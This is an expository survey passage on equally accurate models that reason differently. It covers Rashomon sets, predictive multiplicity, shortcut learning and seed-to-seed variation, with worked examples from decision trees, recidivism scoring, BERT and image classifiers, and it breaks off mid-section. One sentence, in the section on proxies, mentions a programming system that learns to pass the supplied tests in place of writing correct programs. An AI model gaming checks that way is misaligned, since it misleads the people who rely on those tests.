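# Equally accurate models that reason differently, and what they mean for intended generalization

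## What it means for equally accurate models to reason differently

A machine-learning model is a function from inputs, such as images or loan applications, to outputs, such as labels or credit decisions. Training searches a large family of functions for one that reproduces a set of examples with few errors. The examples rarely single out one function. Several models can be equally accurate on them, and on new examples from the same source, while using different features of the input or combining the same features differently. This difference may matter little while inputs keep coming from that source. But models that agreed until then can give different answers to an input that the examples did not cover, and the people who trained them usually wanted one particular answer.

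The usual name for this is the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) took from the Kurosawa film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same incident. In his simplest example, an analyst wants the best linear regression equation that uses five of 30 candidate variables. There are about 140,000 possible subsets, and generally many of them produce equations with an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman printed three such equations as an illustration, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He found the same effect in decision trees, where removing a random 2–3% of the data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights, and it ended in 32 distinct minima with about equal test error.

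Breiman was concerned with explanation. If two statisticians fit equally good models and draw different conclusions from them about what drives the outcome, neither has grounds to prefer their own. Philosophers of science call this problem contrastive underdetermination, and *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) uses the same term. D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, loosely compares it to a lack of identification in causal inference, where many causal models are compatible with one distribution of observations.

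### The Rashomon set

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, gave the effect a formal definition. In slightly simplified notation, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f_ref) + ε }

Here F is the model class (say, all decision trees up to a certain depth), L(f) is the loss of model f, f_ref is a reference model, and the tolerance ε is how much more loss than f_ref a model can have and still count as near-optimal. The size of the set depends on all four.

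Fisher and colleagues fix the reference model in advance, and it need not be the best one available. Their example is a flowchart that a hospital already uses to predict injury severity. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) instead uses the best-fitting model in a chosen class, so the Rashomon set contains every model in that class whose loss is within a stated tolerance of the best model's. The two definitions can produce very different sets. If the flowchart errs on 20% of patients and the best model on 15%, a tolerance of one percentage point admits models with error rates up to 21% under the first definition but only up to 16% under the second.

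Enlarging the model class usually adds members to the Rashomon set, but it can also remove some, because a new and better model lowers the best loss against which the others are compared. Membership also depends on the loss, which an analyst can compute on the training sample or define over the whole population. If the loss includes a penalty for complexity, a large tree that makes no errors may still be excluded. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) describes a tolerance of a 1–3% drop in accuracy as typical. At zero tolerance, the set contains only the exact optima, and *REALITrees* (2026) identifies it with the "version space" of classical learning theory.

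The size of a set of equally accurate models depends on how it is measured. Models in a finite class can be counted, but a continuous class contains infinitely many, so Semenova and colleagues measure the set's volume instead. They can weight this volume by a prior distribution over functions, and a different prior gives a different volume. For neural networks, the exact set generally can't be determined, so researchers train many networks and keep those that perform close to the best. This samples only the part of the set that their training procedure reaches.

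Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025) argue in *Systemizing Multiplicity* that a single loss is too narrow a test of whether two models are interchangeable. They replace it with a list of metrics, each with its own threshold. A developer can then shrink the set of interchangeable models without changing the training data by adding a requirement, such as accuracy on scans from a second hospital.

### Number, disagreement and route

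The near-optimal models in a large Rashomon set may still behave alike. The literature has sometimes conflated three questions: how many near-optimal models exist, how often they disagree on particular inputs, and whether they reach the same output through different reasoning.

Disagreement on individual inputs among equally accurate models is called predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure it in two ways. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one competing model contradicts the baseline model. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if a developer swapped the baseline for one competitor. Their smallest example has 100 points, 25 at each corner of a square, with positive labels at two opposite corners and negative labels at the other two. No straight line separates the labels, so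 the best linear classifiers get one corner wrong, and there are four ways to do that. All four classifiers are 75% accurate, and any two of them disagree on 50 points, so discrepancy is 50%. Whichever one is the baseline, every point gets a different label from at least one of the other three, so ambiguity is 100%. On real data about criminal reoffending, Marx, Calmon and Ustun found that a model only 1% less accurate than the best one contradicted it on over 17% of people, and that the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

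When there are only two labels, two models can disagree on an input only if one of them is wrong about it, which limits how often accurate models can disagree. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy on the training data cannot exceed twice the baseline's error rate plus the tolerance. If the baseline makes no errors and the tolerance is zero, this bound is zero, so models that fit the training data perfectly never disagree on it. They can differ only in how they reach their outputs and in what they would output on other inputs.

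Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, call a difference of route procedural multiplicity. They cite two credit-scoring models that make identical predictions on every data point, one on the basis of gender and the other on the basis of income and tax payments. Predictive multiplicity implies procedural multiplicity, since two models that give different outputs must differ in their decision surfaces, the boundaries they draw between classes. The reverse does not hold on any finite dataset, although two models with different decision surfaces will part ways on some possible input. (Two networks could also compute exactly the same function through different internal steps. No input would ever expose that difference, so it bears on understanding the network more than on predicting its behavior.)

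In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks while varying one source of randomness at a time. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally gave smaller Rashomon sets than varying the order of the data, but the members of the smaller sets tended to disagree more. They did so even though the measure of disagreement favors larger sets. It counts every test input on which any two members differ, so adding members can raise it but never lower it. Networks with different starting weights also overlapped less in the features ranked highest by attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to an output. This was true even where the networks agreed on the label. Apicella and colleagues caution that attribution scores are not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

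### Intended strategies and proxies

Here, a model's strategy means the features or internal computation it uses to reach its outputs. Different strategies can produce the same score, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) show in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were smaller and always at the top left or bottom right. Rules based on shape, the number of white pixels or location would therefore all pass a test on images drawn from the same source (in-distribution images). The network learned location, and it did no better than random guessing on images that broke the pattern (out-of-distribution images).

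Most people would have intended the network to use shape. The intended strategy is the one that behaves as the designers want on new inputs, and the input feature it uses, here shape, is the core feature. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intention lies with the observer, and that the network could not have inferred it from the training images. A proxy is anything that correlates with the intended target in training but may not elsewhere. Location and pixel count are shortcuts, which are proxies present in the input that a classifier can use to predict the label. Other proxies are not input features. For example, a programming system that learns to pass the supplied tests has learned a proxy for writing correct programs.

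### Underspecification and structural conflict

A model can come to rely on a proxy for two different reasons. One is that another feature would have worked just as well in training, as shape would have in the stars-and-moons case, where the model used location. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with similar in-distribution performance. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently outside that distribution. Underspecification is similar to having a large Rashomon set, but it concerns only the models a procedure could return, so a near-optimal model that no training run would find belongs to the Rashomon set but doesn't contribute to underspecification.

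In other cases the proxy does predict better. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show. If so, the ink carried information that the rest of the photograph lacked, and the most accurate model on that data had to use it. In deployment there would be no ink, because the model is supposed to help the doctor decide. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formally defines the condition as one in which, given the core feature, the spurious feature still carries information about the target in training but carries none in deployment. Read strictly, that definition excludes the stars and moons example, because location adds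 no information there once the shape is known.

Under underspecification, the Rashomon set contains both the intended strategy and its rivals. Under structural conflict, the intended strategy has a higher training loss than the proxy and may be outside the set if the tolerance is small. If reading the lesion gives 90% accuracy and reading the ink gives 95%, a tolerance of three points excludes the model that the designers want, and minimizing training loss favors the model that reads the ink. With underspecification, the designers may be able to get the intended strategy without losing accuracy, as the results of D'Amour and colleagues suggest.

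The same paper proposes a way to tell structural conflict from underspecification. Identically trained models should all show the same defect if structural conflict is to blame, but they should vary if underspecification is. The researchers retrained large practical systems, changing only the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, and found that the resulting models did vary.

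### Five features that always agree

Training data can fit many different rules. Suppose an object has a core feature, shape, and four others (color, size, texture and background). Each feature takes the value 0 or 1, and the correct label is the value of shape. In training, all five features always have the same value, so a learner sees only two patterns, 00000 with label 0 and 11111 with label 1.

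Five two-valued features make 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns, and a Boolean rule assigns 0 or 1 to each. The training data fix the answer for two patterns and leave the other 30 open, so 2³⁰ rules, about 1.07 billion, fit perfectly. Only five of them copy a single feature, and one of those copies shape. If the two training patterns are equally common, a rule that gets either one wrong is wrong at least half the time, so any tolerance below 50 percentage points gives the same Rashomon set.

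These rules behave identically in training but differ a great deal elsewhere. The rule that copies color contradicts the rule that copies shape on 16 of the 30 unseen patterns, slightly more often than chance. Using the core feature, shape, does not guarantee that a rule answers correctly. Only 2¹⁴ (16,384) of the billion fitting rules ignore shape altogether, and nearly all of the billion depend on it for some patterns but still give wrong answers on others.

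The billion is a fact about the class of rules as much as about the data. Narrower classes give far smaller counts from the same two examples:

| Class of rules | Rules that fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| Any Boolean rule | 1,073,741,824 |
| Monotone rules (raising a feature from 0 to 1 never lowers the output) | 7,579 |
| "All of these features are 1", for any non-empty choice of features | 31 |
| Copies of one feature | 5 |

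The intended rule is a member of every class in the table, and in none of them do the data single it out.

The example also helps explain a disagreement in the literature. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, ties the effect to noise and argues that it may be weaker in problems such as image recognition, where the input determines the label. D'Amour holds that it is more pronounced in the very flexible models that dominate image recognition. They seem to be addressing different questions. Rudin is explaining why many models, including simple ones, perform about equally well on noisy data, while D'Amour is concerned with models that match on a test set but process the input differently. The five-feature task has no noise, yet a billion rules fit it because the examples cover so few of the possible inputs.

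Counting treats every rule that fits the data as equally likely, but training favors some over others. A training procedure's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one fitting model to another, and it can be strong enough to make the count a poor guide to what a network will learn. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment much like the example above. Networks were trained on images in which color, shape, scale and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, then tested on images where the cues conflicted. A rule drawn at random from all those that fit would almost never copy one cue, but two of the three network types copied color almost exactly, and the third leaned heavily toward it. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a related preference for a simple shortcut in a small network.

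Scimeca and colleagues repeated their runs from ten random starting points and saw little variation, even though they had designed the data so that every cue was equally predictive. This limits the test that D'Amour and colleagues propose. Variation across seeds is good evidence of underspecification, but when every run learns the same proxy, the cause may be a shared inductive bias rather than any advantage of the proxy in the data.

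## Counting near-optimal models where they can be listed or measured

For a few kinds of model, researchers can list or measure the whole Rashomon set instead of sampling from it. For linear regression, a formula gives the size of the set, and for decision trees, algorithms can list every near-optimal tree if the trees are small.

### Volume and ratio

Semenova and colleagues call the size of a Rashomon set its Rashomon volume, whether that size is a count or a measured volume. The Rashomon ratio is this volume divided by the volume of the whole model class, which gives the probability that a model drawn at random from the class is near-optimal.

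A linear regression model with p features is a list of p weights, so a set of such models is a region of p-dimensional space. Squared error rises like a bowl as the weights move away from their best values, and the near-optimal weights therefore fill an ellipsoid centered on the best ones. Semenova and colleagues derive its volume for ridge regression, which adds a penalty of C times the sum of the squared weights:

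V = [ π^(p/2) θ^(p/2) / Γ(p/2 + 1) ] × ∏ᵢ 1/√(σᵢ² + C)

The bracketed term is the volume of a p-dimensional ball with radius √θ, where θ is the tolerance, measured in total squared error over the dataset. Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The product has one term for each of p perpendicular directions, and σᵢ, a singular value of the data matrix, measures how widely the data spread along direction i. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions where the data spread widely, because a small change in the weights there alters the predictions a lot. It is longer where the data barely spread, because the weights can move far without raising the error much. The penalty C limits how far they can move, and setting it to zero gives ordinary least squares.

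The labels determine the ellipsoid's position, but for a given tolerance its volume depends only on the features and the penalty. Semenova and colleagues note that in other model classes the volume generally depends on the labels too.

Suppose there are two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The best weights are (0.5, 0.5), and the tolerance is 0.01 in mean squared error. Moving the weights by (d₁, d₂) raises the mean squared error by

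d₁² + d₂² + 2 × 0.99 × d₁d₂

Moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) changes the weights by (0.5, −0.5) and raises the loss by 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.495 = 0.005. Moving to (0, 1) raises it by the same amount. Both models are well inside the set, though each puts all its weight on a different feature. Even (1.2, −0.2), which gives the second feature the wrong sign, raises the loss by only 0.0098.

On data like the training data, the predictions of (1, 0) and (0, 1) typically differ by about 0.14. On an input where the first feature is 1 and the second is −1, they predict 1 and −1. The training data would practically never contain such an input, because a gap of 2 between the features is 14 standard deviations from the average.

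With 1,000 data points, the squared singular values are 1,990 and 10 and the total tolerance is 10, so the formula gives this set an area of 10π/√19,900, or about 0.22. If the features were uncorrelated, the area would be 0.03. The correlation makes the set seven times larger by stretching it along the line on which one feature substitutes for the other.

### Listing every good tree

A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of questions, such as whether a defendant has more than three prior offenses, and each path ends at a leaf that gives the prediction. With 20 yes/no features, there are about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees up to four questions deep, too many to check one at a time. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) introduced TreeFARMS, an algorithm that still finds all the near-optimal trees, so that users can choose among them.

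TreeFARMS scores a tree by its error rate plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. It first finds the best possible score and sets a threshold a certain percentage above it. It then builds trees piece by piece and computes the lowest score each unfinished tree could still reach. Suppose the best score is 0.20, the threshold is 0.22 and each leaf adds 0.01. An unfinished tree has four leaves, and the ones that are already final misclassify 19% of the data. Even if the rest of the tree made no mistakes, its score would be at least 0.23, so the algorithm can discard it and every tree that could grow from it. This lower bound is tighter when the data contain people with identical features and different outcomes, since no tree can classify them all correctly.

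The remaining subtrees are still numerous, but many have exactly the same score, and TreeFARMS stores those together. It then builds complete trees by pairing left and right branches whose scores add up to no more than the threshold.

On Monk2, a small benchmark dataset, Xin and colleagues found about 10⁸ trees within 10% of the best score in about 46 seconds. In the same time, a standard method for sampling trees found 488 distinct ones, and other methods found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods were not within 10% of the best score. On COMPAS, a dataset about rearrest in the US criminal justice system, Xin and colleagues found 10¹² trees using a smaller leaf penalty and a 15% tolerance.

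These totals overstate the variety, because different trees can encode the same function. A tree that splits on age and then prior offenses may make the same predictions as one that splits in the opposite order. In *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025) reduced every tree in several Rashomon sets to a logical formula and counted the different functions that remained. The table gives their averages.

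| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Distinct functions |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (rearrest) | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Coupon (accepting a coupon) | 666 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 4,657 |

Between 80% and 92% of the trees were duplicates in this sense. Thousands of different functions still remained in some cases, so duplicates account for only part of the Rashomon effect. The COMPAS figure is about a hundred million times smaller than the 10¹² above, mostly because the penalty and tolerance differ, so a count of near-optimal trees is hard to interpret without those settings.

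The leaf penalty also keeps many larger trees off a list of near-optimal sparse trees, even though they are just as accurate as the trees on it. At 0.01 per leaf, a tree with three extra leaves must be three percentage points more accurate to get the same score. TreeFARMS also needs yes/no features, so analysts usually convert a continuous quantity such as income into a few of them first. *ArborEnum* (2026) presents a method that works with continuous features directly, and its experiments show that a coarse conversion can miss good trees, important variables and disagreements between models.

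*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) describes an algorithm that lists trees from best to worst, up to 100 times faster than TreeFARMS. But the time and memory required by exact methods still grow exponentially with the depth of the trees and the number of features. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses quick estimates to decide which branches to explore. It isn't guaranteed to find every tree, but in the paper's tests it regularly recovered almost the whole set with a small fraction of the time and memory that exact methods need.

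### Deeper trees and noisier data

A set of a trillion trees can still be a tiny share of its class. Semenova and colleagues estimated this ratio for trees of depth seven on 38 datasets, with a tolerance of five percentage points, and the ratios they classed as large were around 10⁻³⁷% or 10⁻³⁸%.

They also tracked the ratio as they raised the depth from one to seven. At first the best tree's error fell while the ratio stayed about the same or grew. Past some depth the error stopped improving much and the ratio dropped steeply. Every dataset showed all or part of this pattern. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that simpler model classes had larger ratios on 19 datasets, and proves this for decision trees under certain assumptions. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows exponentially faster than the number of good ones.

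A falling ratio therefore does not mean that there are fewer good models. The earlier five-feature example shows this. All five rules that copy a single feature fit the training data, a ratio of 100%. Only a quarter of all Boolean rules fit, but that is over a billion rules.

The 2023 paper also explains why ratios are often large for data about people, where outcomes such as rearrest are partly a matter of chance. The explanation has four steps:

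1. Random errors in the labels make a model's measured loss more variable. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and 20% of the labels then flip at random, its measured error becomes 26%, and the variance of its loss on a single example rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. With more variable losses, performance on the training data becomes a worse guide to performance on new data.
3. Analysts notice this gap when they validate their models, and they switch to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
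4. The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio.

The third step is a human decision, so this is partly an account of how analysts behave. It also explains a larger *ratio*, which can occur even when the number of models is smaller. Semenova and colleagues add that even if the analyst changes nothing, near-optimal models tend to disagree more about the data as label noise increases.

One reason may be that random flips pull every error rate toward 50%, which narrows the gaps between models. In the earlier example, the skin-lesion classifier that reads the lesion is 90% accurate, and the one that reads the surgical ink is 95% accurate. If 20% of the labels flip at random, their measured accuracies become 74% and 77%. A tolerance of three points excluded the lesion model before the flips and now just includes it. The noise adds the intended strategy to the set without improving it, and also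 adds every other model that was within five points of the best.

### Which features the good models need

Breiman worried that equally good models can give different accounts of which variables matter. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting the whole range of answers, which they call model class reliance. To measure how much one model relies on a feature, an analyst swaps that feature's values between examples, which breaks its link to the outcome, and divides the new error by the old one. A value of 1 means the swap did not change the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest value among models in the Rashomon set.

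These extremes are hard to find for decision trees without the full set. Xin and colleagues calculated them exactly from the full list TreeFARMS produces, using a version of the measure that adds the leaf penalty to both errors. In a survey about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, two features recording how often a person goes to bars had both the highest minimum and the highest maximum. Every good tree relied on them more than on anything else. On COMPAS, features about prior offenses had high maximums, so at least some good trees relied on them heavily.

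The minimum is more useful for judging whether a proxy is avoidable. If the minimum is well above 1, every near-optimal model in the class relies on the feature. When that feature is a proxy, the designers face the structural conflict described earlier, because avoiding the proxy would reduce accuracy by more than the tolerance allows. If the minimum is 1 or less, at least one near-optimal model does not rely on the feature.

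Looking at one feature at a time can mislead, though. In the regression example with two correlated features, both minimums are no higher than 1 because (1, 0) ignores one feature and (0, 1) ignores the other, but a model that ignored both would be useless.

### Disagreement about individual people

Two models can rely on different features and still make the same prediction for nearly everyone. Marx and colleagues computed how much disagreement is possible among linear classifiers that predict recidivism. To measure ambiguity, they took each person in turn and searched for the most accurate classifier that contradicts the baseline's prediction for that person, then counted the people for whom this classifier was still near-optimal. To measure discrepancy, they searched for the near-optimal classifier that disagrees with the baseline most often.

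The earlier figures of 44% ambiguity and 17% discrepancy came from one of the eight datasets. Across all eight, with a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. It also varied by group. In data on violent reoffending, the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9% of African Americans and 37.2% of white people.

Marx and colleagues also tried the more ordinary approach of training 1,100 logistic regression models with different penalties and comparing them. On the dataset where exhaustive search had found the true ambiguity to be 44% and the true discrepancy 17%, this approach found only 10% and 7%.

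*Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the two measures to models that output a risk score, and counts a large enough change in the score as a conflict. Its results vary considerably depending on whether "near-optimal" is judged by the loss, by how well the model ranks people or by how well its probabilities match actual frequencies. In its rearrest data, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for white people and 98% for Hispanic people.

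*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports a more reassuring result about possible replacements for RisCanvi, a risk assessment tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo trained simple scoring systems, which add up whole-number points, on records of people released from those prisons. They collected 78 of these models within a tolerance of 1% and tested them on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models picked at random agreed about a person 91% of the time, although the points they gave to the same features varied widely.

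The models agreed much more than their error rates required, because they tended to be wrong about the same people. Singh and Castillo prove a lower limit on agreement within a group of models, given their average error. For 78 models that are each wrong about 30% of people, for example, the limit is 57%. Most of the models' disagreements were about people whose scores were close to the cutoff.

Singh and Castillo conclude that having many accurate models need not lead to severe disagreement, contrasting this with earlier work, including that of Marx and colleagues. The two results are closer than they look because they use different measures. The 91% figure is an average over pairs of models, while ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model disagrees with the baseline. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of people, so the corresponding ambiguity is about 30%, well within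 the range that Marx and colleagues found.

The true figure for the Catalan data could be higher. The 78 models came from a time-limited search, and adding models can add disputed cases but not remove them. Singh and Castillo also required their models to have similar error rates across groups and never to lower a person's risk score because of an adverse indicator. This excludes some models that would be near-optimal on accuracy alone, which they suggest may partly explain the high agreement.

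### The case for a simple model in a large set

If a great many models are accurate, it seems likely that at least one of them is simple. Rudin uses this idea to argue against Breiman's view that accuracy generally requires complexity. Semenova and colleagues turn it into a theorem about a complex class of models and a simpler class inside it, which rests on these assumptions:

- Every near-optimal complex model has a simple model close to it, in the sense that the two functions give similar outputs.
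- The loss changes smoothly, so that two similar functions have similar losses.
- The Rashomon set is roomy enough to contain whole neighborhoods of functions, and not just isolated points.

Each neighborhood then contains a simple near-optimal model, so the set contains at least as many simple models as the number of non-overlapping neighborhoods that fit inside it.

The argument depends mainly on the first assumption. Semenova and colleagues also consider the case where the simple class is a random sample of the complex one. If the complex class has 100,000 models and 1% are near-optimal, a sample of 526 will almost certainly include a near-optimal one. But the ratios they measured for real trees were far below 1%. At 10⁻³⁷%, the same calculation requires a sample of more than 10³⁹ models. They describe random sampling as an artificial case, and for real datasets the argument depends on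 simple models being spread well among the complex ones, which is hard to verify.

Their experiments offer some indirect support. On the datasets with the largest ratios, the training accuracies of five learning methods, ranging from logistic regression to random forests, were within about five percentage points, so the simpler methods lost little accuracy. But the methods sometimes performed alike when the ratio was small, so similar performance does not imply a large ratio. Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems because she ties the Rashomon effect to noise.

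Even where the argument works, it does not show that the simple model is the intended one. A classifier that looks only for surgical ink is very simple. In the five-feature example, the rule that copies color is exactly as simple as the rule that copies shape. People can, however, read a simple model and see which feature it uses.

### What these measurements leave out

Volume depends on how the analyst writes the model down. In the regression example, recording the first feature in units ten times smaller makes its values ten times larger and its weights ten times smaller. The area of the set falls from 0.22 to 0.022, although it still contains the same functions. The ratio has a similar weakness because it depends on where the analyst sets the limits of the model class. In this example, the ratio is 1.4% if the weights can lie between −2 and 2, but 0.06% if they can lie between −10 and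 10.

This problem is worse for neural networks, because a huge number of parameter settings can encode the same function. Reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the output. A single layer of 100 units has about 10¹⁵⁸ such orderings. A large volume of near-optimal parameters could therefore contain many strategies or just one.

To avoid this, Semenova and colleagues suggest counting the different patterns of predictions that models make on the dataset. This removes the dependence on parameters, but it also discards the differences that matter most for new inputs. The billion rules that fit the five-feature data all make the same predictions in training, so they would count as a single pattern. McTavish and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing trees on every possible input, which is feasible for small trees because each reduces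 to a short formula.

Exact results also come from a narrow range of models. *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists sparse decision trees, sparse scoring systems and sparse additive models (which add up a separate curve for each feature) as classes where researchers can go through the Rashomon set. The datasets in the exact studies are mostly tables with a few dozen named features and noisy outcomes, unlike the images and text that large networks train on. We can't tell from the tree counts how many strategies such a network could use, or which of them training would reach.

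The exact studies show that a sample can badly understate how much near-optimal models differ. Ordinary methods found only thousands of the hundred million good trees for Monk2, and a pool of 1,100 classifiers showed less than a quarter of the true ambiguity in the rearrest data. Disagreement within a group of trained networks therefore shows that near-optimal networks can differ, but agreement within the group is weak evidence that other near-optimal networks would agree too.

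## Retraining the same model with different random seeds

Nobody can list all the near-optimal versions of a large neural network, so researchers train the network repeatedly, with the same data, architecture and settings but a different random seed each time, and compare the results. Changing the seed alters arbitrary choices such as the starting weights, the order of the examples and which units dropout randomly switches off at each step.

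To test for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues first check that the retrained copies score almost equally on held-out data from the training source. They then run stress tests, which use inputs chosen to reveal how a model generalizes, such as scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. A spread in stress-test scores is convincing evidence of underspecification when it is much larger than the in-distribution spread, the in-distribution scores do not predict it, and it comes from systematic differences between the models rather than noise.

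### Equal fit, different forecasts

Seeds are only one kind of arbitrary choice, and D'Amour and colleagues begin with simpler ones. In a standard model of an epidemic, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

where N is the population, S is the number of people who can still catch the disease, β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S is close to N and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts therefore determine only this growth rate, and many pairs of β and D produce it.

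Suppose infections grow at a rate of 0.3 per day. This fits both a disease with a transmission rate of β = 1.3 that lasts D = 1 day and one with β = 0.35 that lasts D = 20 days. The share of the population infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln βD)/βD, which is about 3% for the first disease and 58% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to simulated early data and found that the forecast depended on the starting value of D used in the search. Epidemiologists avoid the problem by using outside information, such as clinical data on how long patients stay infectious.

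The same thing happens with polygenic risk scores, which are linear models that predict a trait from many genetic variants. Because some variants are strongly correlated, analysts group them into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues used real genetic data to build 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, varying which variants they kept. All 1,000 were about equally accurate on British people from the database that supplied the training data. Their accuracy varied far more on non-British people, and the rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was only 0.135. This resembles the earlier regression example, where two correlated features were interchangeable except on inputs where they differed.

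D'Amour and colleagues also analyzed very wide networks with random first-layer weights. Any two of these networks have nearly the same in-distribution error, but a small input shift chosen to exploit one network's random weights can triple that network's error while barely affecting the other's.

### Fifty image classifiers and a hundred language models

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common deep image classifier, changing only the seed. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Chance variation over 50,000 images could account for at most about 0.2 points of the 2.4-point deviation. Accuracy on the original photographs did not reliably predict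 accuracy on the corrupted ones.

The spread was 0.8 points for images with altered contrast but only 0.3 for those with altered brightness. Training nearly determined how well the networks handled altered brightness, but their performance on pixelated images varied much more.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found a much wider spread in language. They took BERT, a language model already trained on general text, and fine-tuned 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of copies agreed on 93% of the labels on average.

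McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. It fails when the subject and object trade places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. Every copy was at least 93% accurate on pairs where the word-overlap shortcut gives the right answer, so the better copies were not simply reluctant to answer "implied".

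Even the best copy did only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the copies ranged from relying on the shortcut almost completely to relying on it less. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many equally attractive end points, and that small random differences determine which one a run reaches. Later work, recounted in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), supports part of this explanation by showing that the copies that generalized and those that used the shortcut lie in separate low-loss regions of weight space.

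Variation can also enter during pretraining, the general training that comes before fine-tuning. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Accuracy stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the models differed in how closely their associations between gender and occupation followed US employment statistics, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.51. The pretraining seed systematically affected this correlation, even after fine-tuning.

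### Real differences and lucky test sets

Models can also appear to differ in accuracy because the test set is small. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimate for an unlimited test set was 0.21, so most of the spread came from which examples happened to be in the test set. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all of the spread came from real differences in accuracy between runs.

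Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recognition model with two billion parameters (adjustable weights) on 460 hours of English speech, using six seeds. On held-out speech from the same collection, the word error rates of the six runs differed by at most 0.04 points. On Common Voice, a different collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on the original collection had the highest on Common Voice.

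To check that the differences between seeds were not test-set noise, Ginjala and colleagues enlarged one accent test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. For their main measure of inequality between accents, the uncertainty due to the choice of recordings fell by a factor of nine, while the spread between seeds hardly changed. Error rates for Black speakers, the group for which the model performed worst, varied by 4.68 points across seeds. The usual error bar for a single run was 1.76 points wide, because it reflects only the choice of test recordings.

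A developer might respond by training many copies and keeping the one that does best on a stress test. This works only if that copy's advantage carries over to new data. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines networks with certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not change the label the network assigns. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 0.966. For the Mars Frost dataset, the correlation was weak.

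### A lottery in pretraining

In the largest recent study of this kind, *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) repeated pretraining itself. They trained 278 small language models in an artificial world where the correct answers were known. This world contains 5,175 cities, and the training text states geometric facts about them, such as the distance between two cities. The models see each city only as a code number, without its coordinates, so they have to work out a map from these facts.

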